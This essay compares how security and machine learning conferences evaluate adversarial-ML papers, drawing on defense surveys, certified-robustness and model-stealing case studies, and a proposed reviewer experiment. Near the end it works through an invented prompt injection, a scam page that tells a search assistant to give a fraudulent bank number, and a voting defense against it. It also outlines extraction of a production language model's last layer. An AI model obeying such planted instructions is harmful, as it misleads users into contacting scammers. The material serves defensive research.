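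Compressing a model can matter even more. People who run a model on their own computers often round its parameters to save memory. For one copy of CodeLlama, a small model for writing code, the attack success rate was 14% with 8 bits per parameter and 70% with 2 bits. A reviewer can prevent this confusion by asking for the exact version, which is much easier than designing a new attack. None of the 62 papers discussed the problem.

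### A survey of both kinds of conference

Only one survey seems to have applied the same measures to defense papers from both sides. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Line of Defense*, read 183 papers on defenses against backdoors, such as the yellow square on a stop sign. All but two of the papers came from nine conferences: the four security conferences, the three machine learning conferences, a computer vision conference (CVPR) and a general AI conference (AAAI). On three measures they give separate figures:

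| | Security conferences (48 papers) | AI conferences (133 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Considers an adaptive attacker | about 67% | about 55% |
| Reports how often the attack succeeds | about 80% | about 65% |
| Reports accuracy on ordinary inputs | about 39% | about 48% |

The first row is the nearest thing to direct support for the belief that security reviewers are stricter about attackers. It is weak support. If each paper is treated as an independent draw, the standard error of the 12-point difference is

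$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times0.33}{48}+\frac{0.55\times0.45}{133}}\approx 8\text{ points},$$

so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

"Considers" is also an easy standard to meet. Abad and colleagues write in the same paper that defenses are almost never tested against attackers who know about them. That is hard to reconcile with an overall figure of 58%, unless many authors only discussed such an attacker. Authors who do run a test may still test poorly, as happened with many of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

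The AI conferences do better in the last row, which matters because a defense can remove a backdoor by ruining the model's accuracy. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, some defenses did almost exactly that on ImageNet-1K, a set of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. Of the defenses they tested there, only Metasift kept accuracy high while almost eliminating the backdoor. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, and tuning would probably have improved the results for several. Metasift was published at USENIX Security, but one success among 15 selected defenses is too little evidence to rank the conferences.

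Some gaps in the table are also justified, because designers of defenses that only decide whether a model contains a backdoor may sensibly report false alarms instead of attack success. The security papers used such alternative measures more often than the machine learning papers. Abad and colleagues also recorded whether each paper shared its code, and about 80% did. Their data is public, so others could compare the two groups on code sharing and other practices without rereading the papers.

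Surveys of papers on other attacks give even less basis for comparing security and machine learning conferences. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 papers on protecting federated learning, in which many phones or companies train one model together without handing over their data. About 40% of the papers tested only simple attacks, such as swapping labels, and about 30% used only handwritten digits, on which even an undefended model is hard to disrupt. The papers come from security conferences, machine learning conferences and elsewhere, but the published percentages combine them all. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) classifies only papers from NeurIPS 2020 and uses different criteria. There seems to be no survey of jailbreak papers that compares security and machine learning conferences.

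### Why published papers can't settle the question

A larger survey would give more precise percentages, but it would still cover only the papers that reviewers accepted. Suppose a security conference and a machine learning conference each receive 100 defense papers, with these results:

| | Weakly tested | Well tested | Accepted | Weak share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security conference | 40 submitted, 8 accepted | 60 submitted, 12 accepted | 20 | 40% |
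| Machine learning conference | 70 submitted, 7 accepted | 30 submitted, 9 accepted | 16 | 44% |

In this invented example, the security reviewers accept a fifth of the well-tested papers and a fifth of the weak ones. The machine learning reviewers are three times as likely to accept a well-tested paper as a weak one, but weak papers still make up a slightly larger share of what their conference publishes than of what the security conference publishes, because authors sent it more of them. In practice, authors who have worked hardest on a realistic attacker have good reason to submit to a security conference.

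Rejected papers cause a related problem. If USENIX reviewers reject a defense for lack of an adaptive attack, the authors may add one and publish at ICML. A survey would then credit ICML's reviewers with an improvement that USENIX's reviewers demanded. If the authors change nothing and ICML accepts the paper, the survey would correctly count a weak paper at ICML but miss that USENIX had rejected it. Published papers seldom list the conferences that rejected them.

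The mix of attack and defense papers also differs between security and AI venues. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 attack and defense papers cited in 16 surveys of the field. Attack papers outnumbered defense papers by 2.1 to 1 at security venues and by 1.12 to 1 at AI venues. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defenses than attacks. The exact ratios are unreliable because they depend on which papers the surveys cite, and one survey, on black-box attacks, cites 34 times as many attacks as defenses. But the security ratio, equivalent to about 68% attacks, is roughly in line with the 72% that Apruzzese and colleagues found by reading whole proceedings.

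Such a difference in the mix can produce a false difference in quality. Suppose 80% of attack papers and 50% of defense papers meet some standard, regardless of where they appear. With attacks making up 68% of papers at security conferences and 46% at machine learning conferences, the overall shares are

$$0.68\times80\%+0.32\times50\%\approx70\%,\qquad 0.46\times80\%+0.54\times50\%\approx64\%.$$

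The security conferences seem six points ahead, although their reviewers and those at machine learning conferences enforce the standard equally. Comparing defenses only with defenses removes this discrepancy, but topics within each group may also differ.

Comparing the 51% of security papers with public code to the 67% at ICML 2019 in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), or to the still higher share at NeurIPS that year, can mislead because the two conference figures cover every topic in machine learning and sharing habits change over time. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the machine learning and vision conferences it covers, after several years of growth.

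Finally, security reviewers and machine learning reviewers are not separate groups, because some people review for both kinds of conference. Nobody seems to have measured the overlap. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) matched names on published lists of reviewers and found that 46% of all the people who reviewed for ICML 2023 or NeurIPS 2022 reviewed for both. Matching names could be a start for security conferences too, but their committees are so small that a percentage of the combined list would mislead. Even if all 167 members of the 2025 NDSS committee had also reviewed for ICLR 2026, they would make up less than 1% of that list. A more useful figure would be the share of each security committee that also reviews for machine learning conferences and, for this subject, the share of the committee's machine learning specialists who do.

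### A study that could settle it

A better survey could start with a random sample of defense papers from all seven conferences, matched by year and type of attack. The researchers would hide each paper's origin from its assessors and ask its authors where they had submitted it before. They would also have to attack every defense with about the same effort, since a checklist can't show whether a defense works. They would need about 255 papers from each field to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 67% and 55%. The security conferences published only 48 backdoor defenses from 2019 to 2025, so the sample would have to include other kinds of defense.

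This would measure the quality of published papers well, but it would provide little evidence about reviewers. Comparing reviewers requires those from security and machine learning conferences to judge the same manuscripts. A team could collect 80 unpublished defense papers, with their authors' permission, and prepare a second version of each with a known fault. The fault might be an attack that stops after five steps in some papers and an attack not adapted to the defense in others.

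Four panels of three people would each read one version of every paper. Two panels would have security reviewers and two would have machine learning reviewers, none of whom regularly review for both fields. In each field, one panel would use the CCS criteria and the other the ICML form. If the CCS criteria help both groups notice the faults, ICML could adopt them. If security reviewers do better whichever form they use, the advantage comes from their training, which is harder to copy.

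The team should count how often each panel finds the planted fault and how often it objects to the evaluation in a sound paper. Without the second count, a panel that complains about everything would score best. Panels would also disagree for reasons unrelated to which side their reviewers come from. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports a correlation of only 0.55 between the average scores that two NeurIPS committees gave the same papers in 2014. It would therefore be worth giving some papers to two panels of the same kind to see how much they differ.

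The main experiment would take 960 reviews, about a quarter of what the NDSS committee wrote in 2025. It would probably detect a difference if one side found 50% of the faults and the other 70%, but it would be too small to detect a difference of five percentage points. Volunteers who know they are in an experiment may also read more carefully than reviewers with twenty papers to finish. Program chairs could avoid that by putting the test papers into a real review cycle, as NeurIPS did with its duplicates, but they would need reviewers' consent first and would have to remove the faulty papers before publication.

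## How do authors shape work for each kind of conference?

A team that chooses a conference also chooses how much it can write. These are the latest limits:

| Conference | Main text at submission | References and appendices | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | 13 pages | No limit | 20 pages in total |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | 13 pages | 5 pages | 18 pages in total |
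| NDSS 2027 | 13 pages | Not counted | 18 pages in total |
| ACM CCS 2026 | 12 pages | Not counted | |
| ICLR 2027 | 9 pages | No limit | 10 pages of main text |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 9 pages | Not counted | 10 pages of main text |
| ICML 2026 | 8 pages | No limit | 9 pages of main text |

Page counts understate the difference for NeurIPS and ICLR, whose papers have a single, fairly narrow column. The text on a USENIX page fills a block of 7 by 9 inches, and on a NeurIPS page 5.5 by 9, so the two limits work out at

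$$13\times7\times9=819\qquad\text{and}\qquad 9\times5.5\times9\approx446$$

square inches. NeurIPS sets its lines closer together, so a USENIX author probably gets about 60% more words. That leaves room to explain who the attacker is, how the whole system works and what a defense costs to run.

A paper with twenty pages of proofs fits more easily at ICML or ICLR, which never limit appendices, despite their shorter main text. The IEEE symposium allows five pages for references and appendices together. USENIX sets no limit at first, but an accepted paper must fit into 20 pages in total, and NDSS lets authors divide 18 pages as they like. Reviewers at USENIX, CCS, ICLR and the IEEE symposium don't have to read appendices, so a crucial experiment belongs in the main text there. ICLR allows a tenth page during the discussion, where authors can add results that reviewers ask for.

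### One defense at two conferences

Two teams published the same certified defense about a year apart, one at a security conference and one at a machine learning conference. The defense classifies hundreds or thousands of copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and picks the label that does best overall. An attacker's small change to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a label that leads by enough.

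*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) calls the defense PixelDP and appeared at the IEEE symposium in 2019. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) appeared at ICML. It credits PixelDP and explains that the name changed because the new proof no longer needs differential privacy, the "DP" in PixelDP.

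The introductions differ, roughly as one would expect, in how much they discuss harm. Lecuyer and colleagues begin with settings where fooling a model could be harmful, such as self-driving cars, malware detection and critical infrastructure. They describe a sticker that makes a car read a stop sign as a yield sign, then recount how researchers kept breaking each other's defenses. Cohen and colleagues begin with the failure of accurate image classifiers on small, deliberately chosen changes. They also mention the broken defenses, but give no example of an attack that harms someone.

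However, the security paper doesn't describe its attacker much more fully than the machine learning paper does. Lecuyer and colleagues limit the norm of the attacker's change and mention other attacks without addressing them. Both papers would need a fuller description of the attacker to meet the four-part rule that USENIX and CCS now apply. Both teams did consider how someone might get around the guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues mention an attacker who submits the same image many times or controls the source of the noise. Cohen and colleagues mention one who engineers a near-tie so that the program declines to answer.

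The theory is where the papers differ most. Differential privacy is a way to publish results from a database without revealing much about any one record. Changing a record may multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Lecuyer and colleagues treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the average scores of the two leading labels, the answer is safe when

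$$s_1>e^{2\epsilon}s_2+(1+e^{\epsilon})\,\delta.$$

Cohen and colleagues asked instead which classifier would be easiest to fool, out of all those that would give the observed votes. It turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two leading labels get shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the votes, the answer is safe against every change with a straight-line size below

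$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger $R$ from the vote shares alone.

Suppose one label gets 90% of the votes and another gets 10%. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives $R\approx1.28\sigma$. For the same classifier and kind of noise, the PixelDP condition gives about $0.39\sigma$ with the best choice of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, which is less than a third as much.

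Lecuyer and colleagues spend more of their paper on engineering. They discuss four places to add the noise: in the image, after the network's first layer, deeper in the network, or in a small separate network in front of it. The last option let them protect Inception, a large image classifier from Google, without changing its structure.

The paper organizes its experiments around four questions: how much the noise lowers ordinary accuracy, what accuracy can be certified, how the defense performs under attack, and how much computation it needs. At one setting, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. Certifying a prediction typically took 300 noisy copies and 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single pass. The paper also adapts a strong attack to the defense by averaging the gradient over 20 draws of noise at each step, so that randomness does not hide the gradient.

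Cohen and colleagues mostly report certified accuracy at different sizes of change to the input. They compare their method with three earlier certified defenses and show how the results depend on the amount of noise, the number of samples and the permitted chance of error. They used an attack to see how close their theorem came to the true limit, whereas Lecuyer and colleagues used one to compare defenses. They also report running time, so it isn't only a security concern. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

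Much of this contrast could come from the order of the two papers. In 2018, Lecuyer and colleagues could claim the first certified defense that worked on large networks. By 2019 no new paper could claim that, and a third team had already improved the guarantee, so proving the best possible guarantee was a natural next step. On ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues certified 59% accuracy for changes below 0.09, and Cohen and colleagues later certified 49% for changes of size 0.5. The teams used different networks, so the better proof explains only part of that improvement.

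Cohen and colleagues' theorem would still have been the new part of their paper if they had submitted it to the IEEE symposium instead. The PixelDP paper's attention to engineering looks more like a choice made for security readers, though its authors may write that way for every audience.

### Stealing models in 2016 and 2024

Model stealing means copying a private model by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, presented at USENIX Security, attacked online services that train a model on a customer's data and answer queries to it. The services returned a confidence value with each answer. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, the confidence $p$ for an input $x$ satisfies

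$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta,$$

so every answer gives the attacker one equation for the unknown weights $w$ and constant $\beta$. For example, a model with two input features has three unknowns. If it returns 50% for the input (0, 0), 73.1% for (1, 0) and 88.1% for (0, 1), then $\beta=0$ and the weights are 1 and 2, and the attacker has the whole model. On Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents.

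Large language models are too complicated for this method. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (ICML 2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues stole only the last layer. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, and its last layer turns them into a score for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next. There may be 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand numbers in the list. If $h$ were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, and a third response would add nothing new. The attacker collects responses until new ones stop adding information, and the number needed is $h$. The same responses also reveal the layer's weights, up to a transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

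For under $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models and found that $h$ was 1,024 in one and 2,048 in the other. The two papers compare as follows:

| | USENIX Security 2016 | ICML 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Prediction services leak the models behind them | An outsider can extract exact parameters from a commercial language model |
| Attacker's motives | Free predictions, private training data, evading filters | Mainly what the stolen layer reveals, such as a clue to the model's size |
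| Attacker's access | Based on a comparison of what five services offered | Queries only, with no clues from timing; several kinds of interface |
| Theory | Equation-solving and search algorithms | Lemmas on what the attacker can and cannot recover |
| Offline tests | Models trained on public data | Six downloadable models, where the right answer was known |
| Live targets | The researchers' own models on Amazon and BigML | OpenAI's models, with its approval |
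| Disclosure | A footnote | A paragraph in the introduction, including the companies' response |

In their 2016 paper, Tramèr and colleagues point out that anyone who wants more than 1,150 predictions from one of the BigML models would save money by stealing the model. They also tested the obvious countermeasure of no longer returning confidence values. Attackers could still make near-perfect copies of several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

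Carlini and colleagues start with a "strawman", an imaginary service that returns every score, and then work towards the interfaces that companies actually sold. A mathematician might build up an attack this way, and the choice may reflect the conference. They also investigated an apparent failure, in which their attack returned 757 for GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with $h=768$. They found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

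In most other respects, the ICML paper is what security committees say they want. It has a threat model, a live target and prices for the attack. Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack to every service they knew to be vulnerable, and deleted the stolen data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. ICML gave the paper one of its best paper awards, which suggests that its reviewers care about more than methods and benchmarks.

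The papers were published eight years apart, which probably explains their differences in targets and disclosure better than the conferences do. In 2016 researchers could train a model on Amazon's service themselves and check the stolen copy against it. In 2024 nobody outside OpenAI could do that with its models, so Carlini and colleagues needed the company's help to confirm their result. Companies also had far more to lose by then. The two research groups overlap, since Florian Tramèr is first author of the 2016 paper and last author of the 2024 one. The papers' lengths are weak evidence of how page limits affect authors, because most people who read the 2016 paper online read an extended version.

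### Papers that change sides

The best evidence of tailoring would come from comparing a manuscript before and after its authors moved it from one kind of conference to the other. ICLR makes this possible because it keeps the submitted versions of rejected papers online with their reviews and reveals the authors' names after the decisions. Anyone could therefore match a defense that ICLR rejected with a later paper at USENIX or NDSS. Nobody seems to have done this systematically for attack and defense papers, so claims about how authors rework them rest mostly on anecdotes.

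A study like this would have to separate tailoring from ordinary improvement. If an ICLR reviewer asks for an adaptive attack and the NDSS version has one, the authors may simply have taken good advice. A new page that no ICLR reviewer requested, on who would carry out the attack, would be stronger evidence that they were writing for a security committee. The researchers could also search the reviews for comments that a paper belongs at a security conference, though a reviewer may say this as a polite way to reject a weak paper.

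Moves in the other direction are mostly invisible because security conferences keep their reviews private. The organisers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy seem to expect some repackaging, because their resubmission rules count a paper as the same if it presents the same results from a slightly different angle.

The best-documented changes authors make are those that organisers request. NDSS and CCS ask authors to make the abstract and introduction accessible and compelling to a general security researcher. An author who follows this advice will explain what a gradient is and may cut a paragraph on training schedules.

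Individual researchers' histories provide a little more evidence. After four rejections, Apruzzese took his paper to a journal, not to a machine learning conference. Carlini and Wagner published their attack on defensive distillation at the IEEE symposium and, with Athalye, their attacks on the ICLR defenses at ICML. At least this kind of work can therefore appear at both security and machine learning conferences without fundamental changes, though researchers this successful are hardly typical.

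### One defense, outlined twice

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant that searches the web for the phone number of a bank's fraud department. A scammer owns one of the pages the search returns and has hidden an instruction on it to give the scammer's number instead.

The team's defense makes the model read nine pages separately and propose a number after each. An ordinary program then counts the votes. Suppose the leading number has $a$ votes and the next has $b$. An attacker who controls $t$ of the pages can at worst move $t$ votes from the first to the second, so the answer cannot change if

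$$a-t>b+t,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a-b>2t.$$

If seven pages support one number, one supports another and one gives no number, two malicious pages can't change the answer, because the vote would still be 5 to 3. Three could produce a 4 to 4 tie.

The team tries 100 questions and counts how many the assistant answers correctly:

| | No malicious page | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defense | 88 | 25 | 10 |
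| With the defense, under the best attack found | 81 | 75 | 30 |
| With the defense, proved | 81 | 64 | 12 |

It could divide its pages like this:

| Part of the paper | USENIX Security | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1.5 pages, starting with the phone scam | 1 page, starting with models that confuse data with instructions |
| Related work | 1 | 0.5 |
| Threat model | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Design | 2.5, on the whole assistant | 1.5, on the voting rule |
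| Proof | 0.5 | 1 |
| Main results and comparisons | 2 | 2 |
| Adaptive attacks | 2 | 1 |
| Running costs and wrongly refused answers | 1.5 | In an appendix |
| Limitations and conclusion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 13 | 8 |

The threat model grows proportionally more than any other part of the paper between the ICML and USENIX versions. For ICML, the team can state only what the proof needs, which is that the attacker can write anything on up to $t$ pages, knows how the defense works and cannot touch the program that counts votes. USENIX also asks how general and practical the attack is. The team therefore has to explain how a scammer gets a page into the top nine results and whether one person could get three there, since high search rankings cost more than domain names. The team should also test the attack on more than one search engine and more than one model.

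The design section grows because it has to cover problems that arise with real web pages. Two sites may have the same owner or copy each other's text, so their votes aren't independent. The program has to recognise the same phone number in different formats, and the assistant needs a response for the user when the vote is too close. The ICML version can cover each problem in a sentence and use the space to compare votes over five, nine and fifteen pages.

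The ICML version would have a longer proof. The team would add that its condition is the best possible, because the attacker can always force at least a tie when $a-b\le2t$. Most security reviewers would be satisfied with the inequality and an example.

The team leaves running costs almost entirely out of the ICML version. The defense calls the model nine times instead of once, so at 0.2 cents a call, a service that answers a million such questions a day would pay $18,000 a day instead of $2,000. A security reviewer might also ask why the assistant doesn't just look up the number in a list of banks' official numbers, which would be cheaper and probably safer, so the USENIX version needs a good answer. An ICML reviewer is more likely to ask how the defense compares with other defenses against prompt injection, so the team might never have to answer the more awkward question about the list.

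### Presentation and claims

These changes affect the emphasis but not the results. Both versions can report that the assistant provably answers 64 of 100 questions correctly when an attacker controls one page out of nine, and that the best attack with three pages leaves only 30 correct.

The claim changes if the ICML version omits the results for three malicious pages, if the USENIX introduction extends the claim to protecting people from phone scams in general, or if the ICML title describes a certified defense against prompt injection without mentioning the limit on pages. The guarantee requires several independent pages that contain the same answer. It doesn't cover summarizing a single email, because there are no other pages to include in the vote.

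Moving the results for three pages to an appendix is less clear-cut. Every sentence in the paper would still be true, but reviewers who skip the appendix could accept the defense without learning how easily a richer attacker beats it. The team could check itself by comparing the two abstracts. If any experimental result would support one and contradict the other, the abstracts make different claims.

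A team has good reason to write one paper that meets both standards. With the longer version of every part in the outline, the paper would be 13.5 pages, only half a page over the USENIX limit. For ICML, the team would have to move 5.5 pages to appendices, which is allowed, but reviewers may miss them. The paper by Carlini and colleagues shows how much can fit in an ICML paper.

A fuller paper also saves time after a rejection. A team could move a threat model out of an appendix in the six days between ICML's 2026 decisions and the NDSS deadline, but it could hardly develop one from scratch. Thinking about the attacker early can also improve the research. In the invented example, the team might never have tested three malicious pages if it hadn't asked what a determined scammer could afford.

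Some papers shouldn't try to meet both standards. If a theorem about tiny changes to pixels has no believable attacker, inventing one in the introduction won't make it a security paper, and would only distract ICML readers from the theorem. Likewise, an attack that exploits a bug in one company's software may be valuable to security researchers but teach little about machine learning.

The team also has to choose between the two outlines, because ACM CCS doesn't allow papers that substantially overlap with one already published or under review elsewhere, and the other conferences have similar rules. The team can't publish the voting defense at ICML and then again at a security conference with a longer threat model. But it could write a second paper with new results, for example by measuring how often scammers already control three of the top nine search results for a bank's phone number.
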